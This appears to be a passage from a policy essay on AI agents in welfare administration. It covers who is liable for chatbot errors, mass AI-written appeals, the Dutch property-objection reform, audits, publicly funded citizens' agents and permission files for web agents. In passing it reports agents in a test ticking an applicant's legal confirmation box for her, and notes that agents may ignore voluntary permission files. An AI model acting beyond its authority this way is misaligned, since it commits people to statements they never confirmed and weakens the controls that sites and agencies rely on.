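The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, received a disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. When he had the chance to work overtime in 1986, he asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn. The office gave him a rule that Congress had replaced in 1982, along with an out-of-date official form. He earned $19,936, which was over the limit, and lost six months of payments worth $3,993.

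The court ruled against him because the constitution allows the government to pay out only what Congress has authorised, whatever an official said. It also worried that if wrong advice created a right to payment, agencies would give people less advice. It left open whether wrong advice could ever bind the government in a case that wasn't about public money.

Companies have had less success in disclaiming responsibility for their chatbots. Jake Moffatt booked Air Canada flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot said that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but another page on its website said they could not apply after travelling. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case, the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission",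 held that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

A German court took a similar approach in May 2026. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that the court ordered a cosmetic surgery clinic to stop its chatbot from falsely describing two doctors as specialists. The ruling was not yet final in June. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks courts may be moving towards strict liability for companies' chatbots, which requires no proof of fault. Strict liability would go further than the Canadian decision, which found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care.

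No court or tribunal appears to have made an equivalent ruling on a public body's chatbot. Moffatt's case would be a weak precedent, because the airline's duty of care came from its commercial relationship with a customer. Richmond lost a case about advice from a human, not a machine.

Under British law, DWP cannot lawfully recover an overpayment in some narrow circumstances, as the High Court confirmed in a 2023 case, *R (K)*. According to Shaw, a claimant may successfully challenge recovery if she explained her situation fully and accurately, DWP assured her that the award was correct and kept overpaying her, and she relied on this to her detriment. An agency's agent that had read her file and told her the award was right might provide that kind of assurance, but a chatbot that gives general answers and can't see her claim probably would not.

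The American rule serves a legitimate purpose because it keeps a careless official from giving away money that the legislature refused to spend. But the worry about discouraging advice is weaker for a chatbot. An agency can test a chatbot's answers before launch and correct a wrong one for everybody, which it can't do with thousands of separate conversations at a counter. Currently, the agency saves staff time by offering a chatbot, while the claimant bears most of the loss when the chatbot is wrong.

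### The companies behind the agents

The hairdresser might try to recover the money from the company that made her agent. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that liability is one of the main ways to make companies care about accuracy, and gives AI summaries of laws and government procedures as one example. But the terms of consumer AI products commonly limit what the company will pay and include an instruction to check the output. How enforceable those terms are depends on each country's consumer law.

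Even without such terms, her claim would be smaller than it looks, because the £990 was never hers and a court could say that repaying it puts her back where she should have been. Her loss would be the fine, any charges, and the trouble of repaying money she had already spent in good faith, and few people would sue over that.

A government could sometimes pursue the company directly. eCFR's *Procedures Related to Administrative Hearings Under the Program Fraud Civil Remedies Act* (1991) covers civil penalties for those who make false claims or "cause" others to make them. A fraud law would be a poor fit for an isolated bug, but a company that knew its agent was leaving out instalments and let it keep filing would be more exposed.

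She has no contract with the company that supplied DWP's agent. DWP's contract with the supplier determines whether the supplier has to hand over logs, explain a fault or pay for the damage. If DWP agreed to keep the software's workings secret, it may be unable to tell her why the agent accepted the reports. European courts can examine trade secrets in private, but that helps only people whose cases reach court.

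### The problem of many hands

At least five parties have contributed to one wrong payment: the hairdresser, the maker of her agent, the supplier of DWP's agent, the managers who let it accept reports automatically, and the team that runs the fraud check. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. He rejected blaming only the person at the top or blaming everyone together. He thought we should look at what each person contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it.

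Bovens's definition of accountability gives a practical way to do this, by asking who has to explain, to whom, and with what possible consequence.

| Who | What they could explain | Who can demand it | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hairdresser | What she told her agent and what she checked | DWP, then a tribunal | Repayment and perhaps a fine |
| The maker of her agent | Why it left out the instalments | The hairdresser, if she complains or sues | Little, if its terms hold |
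| DWP | Why it accepted the reports and then alleged fraud | A tribunal, a court or an ombudsman | It may have to drop the penalty |
| The supplier of DWP's agent | How the software checked the reports | DWP | Whatever the contract provides |

The hairdresser is the most certain to face consequences, although she knows the least about how either agent works. Two companies hold much of the information that would explain the error, and a benefits tribunal is unlikely to question either of them. DWP can truthfully say that it received a wrong figure, and the maker of her agent can say that she was supposed to check it.

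### Only people, or the agency whoever erred?

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that only people can hold responsibility in a bureaucracy. Accountability works because officials care about their jobs, status and freedom, and so respond to the threat of losing them. Software can be made to respond to a penalty, but someone can just as easily switch off that response or delete the software's memory. Taking a faulty program offline may be sensible, but they argue that calling this punishment is like treating a swatted fly as a moral agent.

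They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people wrongly attribute it to software. They see this as a result of design choices that an agency can avoid. Their framework has three rules:

- Keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects.
- Make sure that people can verify whether the system is working correctly.
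- Use AI only where it does not weaken the agency's ability to carry out the law faithfully or to provide long-term stability.

The responsible person must also have had real discretion, which rules out simply blaming the official closest to the mistake. No caseworker saw the hairdresser's reports, so responsibility would fall on whoever decided that DWP's agent could accept them without human review. Suppliers would answer to that person, who would ultimately answer to elected politicians.

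Schmitz and Bryson think people can verify a system without understanding its inner workings, by comparing its inputs with its outputs. That test would miss the mistake here, because DWP's agent received a complete report and correctly recorded it as complete. To catch the mistake, someone would have had to check the figure against her bank statements or tax records, which is a different check and takes more work. Their framework is also theoretical and deals with the inside of government, so it is little help with the agent that made the original error. Identifying a responsible manager also does not by itself cancel a person's debt.

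Under a rule of strict responsibility, the agency that deploys a system would bear the financial cost of its mistakes, and the claimant would not have to show who was careless. American food stamp law contains versions of this idea. Older rules in the eCFR make states "strictly liable" to the federal government for certain losses of paper coupons, including thefts and cashiers' errors. If a state overpays a substantial number of households because of a "major systemic error", the statute in OpenJurist's *Disposition of claims* lets the federal government forbid the state to collect the money from them and bill the state instead.

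That second rule is the closest existing model for an agency's faulty agent, since one bug can affect thousands of people in the same way. But the federal government can choose not to use the power, and an error that affects only a few households would not qualify. A broader rule could make agencies more cautious about paying. If DWP had to absorb every overpayment that its agent let through, it might hold up claims from people with irregular earnings until someone had checked them. Claimants would also have less reason to check their own agents.

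Limiting strict responsibility to errors that the agency's own system introduces would avoid most of this. The hairdresser would still owe £990, because her agent filed the wrong figure. If she had reported the right figure and DWP's agent had misread it, she would owe nothing, and DWP could try to recover the loss from its supplier. A tribunal would need to know exactly what each agent sent and received to apply that rule.

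## Which safeguards would keep discretion and appeals working?

Rules about who pays for an agent's mistake help only after someone has found the mistake. Finding mistakes takes staff time, and an agency with a growing backlog of AI-written letters has little to spare. How the agency handles that backlog therefore affects every other safeguard.

### Deterring claims or making room for them

In their study of agentic flooding, Schmitz and colleagues write that an agency can suppress demand or add capacity. Suppressing demand is much faster. The agency can charge a fee, limit how often people file, require an in-person visit or close the online form. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to a public consultation by IP address. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work because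 they worked in earlier surges.

Barriers to appeals can shut out poor and disabled claimants even when their cases are strong. A claimant whose benefit has just stopped may not have £30 for a fee, even if the appeal is worth £700 on average. A cleaner may lose half a day's pay to attend a compulsory appointment, while an office worker can make up the hour later. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to prove that a visitor is human, no longer reliably keep software out, so they may stop a claimant with poor eyesight and let a good AI agent through.

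Fees also don't limit the length of submissions, since someone who has paid £30 can still attach 4,000 pages. Many countries prohibit charging for welfare applications.

| Measure | Speed | Effect on very long submissions | Who is most likely to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Fast | None | People with no spare cash |
| Visit in person | Fast | Little | Disabled people, carers and shift workers |
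| Identity check with a limit per person | Fast only where digital identity exists | None | People without documents or a smartphone |
| Structured form | Slow | Large | People whose situation doesn't fit the boxes |
| Payment without application | Slow, often needs a new law | Nobody has to write | People with missing or wrong records |
| Agency's agent reads the post | Moderate | Large | People whose decisive page the agent leaves out |

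Digital identity helps an agency stop one person from filing under many names, and it lets the agency fill in facts it already holds. It won't help much if many real people each file once.

Payment without application could help claimants most, because it reaches people who would never have applied and leaves no form for an agent to fill in with guesses. It suits benefits that depend on a few recorded facts, such as a child's age, but not a disability benefit such as PIP, where somebody has to find out how an illness affects a person's day. It also depends on records like the ones that produced Robodebt's false debts, so people need a chance to correct the data before the agency acts on it. Redesign on this scale has little precedent as a response to AI. The redesigns that Schmitz and colleagues found were all small, such as a South Korean service for checking that the case numbers in court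 filings are real.

Schmitz and colleagues want governments to prepare before a surge by auditing which services are exposed, planning digital identity for those services and determining which responses are legal. This is sensible because an agency that waits until it has a backlog will probably be limited to measures it can introduce quickly.

### How the Netherlands cut property objections

The Netherlands has reduced one kind of mass objection without charging citizens. Dutch municipalities value every property each year, and the figure affects several taxes. An owner who disagrees can file an objection, which the municipality reviews internally. Firms began to file these objections for owners free of charge. If an objection succeeded, the municipality paid a fixed sum towards legal costs, which went to the firm.

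That sum was €592 for an objection and a hearing, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2023), the government's explanation of its reform. Researchers at the University of Groningen had found that a case took a firm two hours at most, and that firms could add arguments largely automatically. Some owners did not know a firm was litigating in their name. From January 2024, the reform cut the payment to a quarter, or to a tenth if the valuation stood, and made municipalities pay the owner instead of the firm.

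The table's figures come from *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026), a report by the Waarderingskamer, which supervises the valuations. The 2026 counts are provisional.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in home values | 17.0% | 2.8% | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Homes with an objection | 685,000 | 355,000 | 286,000 | 220,000 |
| Filed by no-cure-no-pay firms | 305,000 | 188,000 | 154,000 | 36,000 |
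| Filed by everyone else | 380,000 | 167,000 | 132,000 | 184,000 |
| Share upheld | 33.7% | 33.8% | 30.2% | Due in 2027 |

The tax scholar Arjen Schep thought the law seemed to be working after its first year (*Het was een fijn gesprek, maar uw bezwaar is helaas te laat*, 2025). The 2024 figures are weak evidence for that. Objections from firms fell by 38%, but objections from everyone else, whom the reform did not affect, fell by 56%. Home values had also risen far less than the year before, so owners had less reason to object. The 2026 figures are more convincing, because firms' objections fell by 77% even though home values rose by 10.6%. By then, Parliament had halved the payment again after a setback in the Supreme Court.

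Municipalities paid €14.5 million in legal costs in 2025, down from €41 million in 2023, and court cases about homes fell from 23,600 to 10,400.

Some owners probably lost help that they needed. Waarderingskamer's *Landelijk onderzoek afhandeling (no-cure-no-pay-)bezwaren WOZ 2024* (2024) found that firms won 21% of their objections about homes in 2023, compared with 42% for everyone else. Even so, firms won about 52,600 objections in the municipalities studied. At those success rates, the 118,000 firm objections that disappeared between 2025 and 2026 would have produced about 25,000 successes, and the 52,000 extra objections from everyone else would produce about 22,000. On this rough estimate, owners have nearly made up the loss themselves. But higher values would have brought in more objections anyway, and the Waarderingskamer notes in its covering letter that the owners' figure includes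 complaints settled informally. It also reports that some groups of residents remain much less willing to object than others.

The case note *FED 2025/109* (2025) describes an exception that favours better-off owners. The Supreme Court held that a client who pays a fixed fee of €750 at the start is not using a no-cure-no-pay service, and so qualifies for higher compensation.

In questions published by the Tweede Kamer, one party asked why the government was not doing more about the bad valuations that gave the firms grounds to object. The question was fair, because in more than half of the firms' successful objections about homes, the municipality had details such as the state of repair wrong. A 2026 rule now requires municipalities to check such details with owners periodically before setting the value. Benefit agencies could learn most from this part of the Dutch approach, because it prevents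 errors rather than complaints about them.

The cut in fees is harder to copy because it worked by removing a firm's profit, and a claimant who writes her own objection with a chatbot has no such profit. It could still work against companies that use AI agents to file claims in bulk for a share of the proceeds.

Municipalities also settle more complaints by phone, and Schep warns that a phone call does not extend the deadline for a formal objection. An owner who waits for the result of a call can miss the deadline and lose the right to a review. Schep suggests sending a written summary after each call and considers treating the call as a provisional objection. Benefit agencies would need the same rule if their AI agents negotiated with claimants' agents, because weeks of messages could use up the month allowed for requesting a review.

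### Keeping decisions open to correction

Pausing recovery during a review would have kept some of the people accused in Michigan from losing tax refunds and wages, but only those who knew to ask for a review. The agency should therefore also pause recovery when its letters are returned undelivered or it has no sign that the person received them.

Pausing collection while a debt is contested costs less than it seems. If 10,000 people each contest a £1,000 debt for six months, the state collects £10 million six months late. At 4% interest, that delay costs about £200,000, or £20 a person. Some people would object just to gain time, especially if an AI agent writes the objection, so the pause could end after internal review unless a tribunal extends it. Continuing to pay a disputed benefit is riskier for the claimant, because she may have to repay several more months of it if she loses, so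 she should be able to decline the payments.

Reviewers also need the original evidence, because they can't tell from a summary what it leaves out. If opening the file adds ten minutes per case, 50,000 cases would take about 8,300 more hours, or roughly five full-time staff for a year. Claimants would also wait slightly longer. The Home Office already requires staff to consult the original evidence in asylum claims, but it has not published a test of whether they do. Showing the summary to claimants as well would be a cheaper way to catch omissions.

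The other safeguards depend on a record of how each decision was made. For an AI agent, the record should include the prompt, the thresholds, the model version, the pages the agent opened and any changes a person made. With these records, Michigan's agency could have shown which fraud findings its software had made alone. Storage is cheap, but detailed records of people's illnesses and finances are a privacy risk, and staff may reasonably dislike having every click logged. Agencies should keep the record until the appeal deadline passes, and longer if someone has appealed.

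None of this would have stopped Robodebt, where the department obeyed each tribunal ruling against it but continued the scheme. An agency that loses a case should have a duty to reopen all similar cases. The duty would also have to cover cases the agency concedes, because otherwise it could avoid reopening the others by cancelling the debt of anyone who looked likely to win, as the department did with Masterton.

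The work required depends on the kind of error. If the software applied a wrong formula, the agency can search its decision records for everyone affected and recalculate. Australia's 2020 refunds are a precedent for this simpler kind of correction, because the government repaid people who had never complained. If the error concerned how officials judged people's behaviour, someone has to read each file again, which the Dutch compensation operation shows can be slow and expensive. People with new claims may wait longer during this review. A serious limitation of the duty is that it can only apply the court's decision to other cases, right or wrong. Until October 2019, it would have spread the Dutch courts' error.

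### Auditing people who never complain

An agency learns little from appeals about people who don't appeal, so it should also check a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged. Suppose auditors re-examine 400 refusals and find 40 errors, an estimated error rate of 10%. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 400), or about 3 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. If the agency refused 20,000 claims that year, it probably refused between 1,400 and 2,600 of them wrongly.

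At two hours a file, the audit takes 800 hours, or about half a year of one person's work. Halving the margin of error would require four times as many files. But a sample of 400 is too small to give precise rates for small groups. If it includes 20 carers and 5 of them were wrongly refused, the rate of wrongful refusals among carers could be between about 11% and 47%. The agency would need to deliberately sample more carers.

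Michigan is the best argument for auditing a random sample of unappealed decisions early. The state later reversed 85% of the fully automated fraud findings that nobody had appealed, so an auditor who had checked 20 of them at random in the first months could have expected to reverse 17.

Auditors must be free to question the rule as well as the arithmetic. Someone who checked Robodebt files by repeating the agency's averaging of annual income would have found no errors. Auditors should also reach their own decision before they see the agency's, to reduce automation bias, and they should work for someone other than the manager whose results they check.

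The Dutch property valuation regulator, the Waarderingskamer, shows that an outside body can do this kind of work and act on what it finds. Before the 2026 valuations went out, it selected 80 municipalities for closer examination. It had to repeat all or part of the examination at about 15 of them because the valuations or underlying data were not good enough, and made two municipalities delay publication until they met its standards. Valuing houses is easier to standardise than judging whether someone had good cause to miss an appointment, but an agency could delay a new system for refusals in the same way.

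### Time and permission to disagree

A caseworker can correct an agent's output only if she has the time to look into the case and the authority to reach a different result. In the example of missed appointments, 1,500 explanations a month scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Spending 20 minutes on each, including a phone call, would take 500 hours a month, the work of about four full-time staff. A review like this would have given the man who spent the morning looking for his mother a real hearing. The added staff time would use up some of the savings that persuaded the agency to buy the software.

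Allowing caseworkers to depart from the software's output costs less than giving them more time, but it has its own risks. If every departure needs a supervisor's signature, busy staff will mostly agree with the software. If nobody reviews departures, caseworkers may make exceptions mainly for people they find sympathetic, as some American welfare case managers seem to have done. A reasonable compromise is to let caseworkers decide, then audit a sample of their departures and a sample of the cases where they agreed with the software.

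Unusual cases need to reach a caseworker, but they are hard to identify. An agency's agent won't refer a case if it can't tell that the case is unusual. Claimants could ask for a person themselves, but every citizen's agent would soon learn to ask, so the requests would no longer show which cases are unusual. The form could include a short box for anything important it doesn't ask about, and a caseworker could read the answer before any refusal. No published trial seems to have tested this.

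Efforts to control the volume of appeals may also shrink discretion. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, the consultant Tom Loosemore describes asking an AI agent whether his council tax band was fair. It told him that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and suggested next steps. He stopped there, but estimates that having the agent research and submit an appeal would have taken one click and cost about 12p. He expects that making appeals harder to submit would start an arms race between governments and citizens, and that governments will instead have to clarify or tighten countless rules. He accepts that this would remove grey areas from policy, which he considers a loss.

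He is right about the loss, which would fall mainly on people whose circumstances the rule-writers did not foresee. A precise list of acceptable reasons for missing an appointment would reduce the number of arguable appeals, but it would also exclude the man in the example. An agency could list the common reasons precisely and keep "or another good reason" at the end, but it would then have to keep enough staff to read what people write there.

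### Who should provide the citizen's agent?

In *Agents for the few, queues for the many*, Luke Jordan and a co-author propose that governments pay for citizens' agents, so that people who can't afford a good one don't fall behind. An "Agent Power of Attorney" would let a person authorise an agent from an approved list to sign for specified services. Companies on the list would receive a fixed public fee for each application they complete successfully, and the state would offer its own agent from the start.

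This would deal with the exclusion that fees and appointments make worse. A clear grant of authority would also be better than agents quietly logging in as their users. The payment rule needs care. Dutch firms filed huge numbers of objections when each success earned them €592, and a fee for each completed application could reward an agent for guessing missing answers. Paying only for applications that prove accurate would help, though companies might then avoid people with complicated lives.

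Jordan and the co-author raise the main objection themselves, which is that approval could become so slow that the list fills up with poor products. Affluent people would then use newer agents off the list, leaving everyone else with the official ones. A list that is too easy to join could admit fraudsters. Jordan and the co-author cite open banking, in which authorised companies can get permission to manage people's accounts, as evidence that governments can run such a system. The comparison is encouraging on security but less so on quality, because moving bank data is a narrower task than arguing about a disability. Requiring agents to pass a fresh test each year to stay approved would keep the list more current.

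A public agent may also have to tell its user to appeal against the government that runs it. A body independent of the benefits agency should therefore control it, as with legal aid in many countries.

### Permission rules and better tests

Agencies also need a way to tell visiting agents what they may do. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small file that any website can publish. The file can state which buttons an agent may press and how often, when it must ask its user to confirm, and whether the site offers a direct data connection. A benefits website could let an agent fill in the form but require the applicant to confirm the legal statement herself. This rule would have stopped the agents in Propel's test from ticking the confirmation box on the applicant's behalf.

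The file takes little effort to write, but agents comply voluntarily. Marro and colleagues compare it with robots.txt, an older file for web crawlers, which the big search engines follow and data scrapers often ignore. Voluntary compliance works when it suits both sides, so an agent has more reason to follow a file that offers a usable route than one that bans it. A blanket ban would also add another form of friction and hurt disabled people who rely on an agent to use the site. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a stricter version in which the server automatically applies different rules according to how each agent identifies itself. The server could therefore apply the wrong rules to an agent that misidentifies itself.

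Tests could show which agents should have access to claims, but the existing ones are poorly suited to this. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, examined more than 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks. They looked for tests that use realistic public-sector tasks, link those tasks into a whole process, and report cost and fairness as well as accuracy. No benchmark met all their criteria. The biggest gaps were in public-sector relevance and in what the tests measured. A language model helped sort the papers, so a few may be in the wrong category.

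Testing the whole process matters most for benefits. In Michigan, the failure involved imported wage data, an unreturned questionnaire and the seizure of a tax refund, and a test of the fraud decision alone would have missed much of it. A better test would give an agent old case files with known outcomes, including some with returned letters and blurred photographs, and follow each case to the final notice. Agencies hold such files but would have to protect the people in them. The same approach would work for citizens' agents, using invented applicants with errors in their details, such as an extra digit in a phone number.

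### When safeguards become barricades

An agency that adopted all of these measures might never finish anything. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, argues that sensible safeguards become rigid requirements as they pass down a cautious bureaucracy. An American security law lets government software teams choose the relevant controls from a list of about 300. But teams routinely have to implement all 300, she writes, because nobody above them wants to approve fewer. This can add months or years to a project, and leaves less time to test whether the software is secure.

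Pahlka feared the same for the White House rules on government AI at the time, which called for public consultation, equity studies, appeals and a right to opt out. Federal consultations on new rules take four years on average, far longer than a version of an AI system stays current. Read literally, the rules might also have let people opt out of the machines that have read handwritten addresses for the Postal Service since the 1960s. She accepts that AI needs constraints but thinks governments should put more effort into hiring and supporting people who understand both the technology and the service.

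Her evidence is a set of examples, and the postal one is hypothetical. Still, the German officials whom Schmitz and colleagues interviewed described something similar, with teams shrinking their projects before the compliance units had seen them. Benefit claimants suffer too, because a delayed tool might have asked for a missing bank statement instead of refusing the claim.

Robodebt and MiDAS had the opposite problem. Both went into full operation quickly, and neither government found out in time how often the results were wrong. Requiring more signatures before launch might not have helped, because Australian officials got Robodebt approved by describing it falsely. Random audits are harder to satisfy with paperwork because auditors check what happened to people. Audits can also justify removing other checks. If auditors examine 400 refusals and find only four errors, the agency has good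 grounds to require fewer supervisor signatures, but if they find 40, it should stop the automatic refusals until it knows why.
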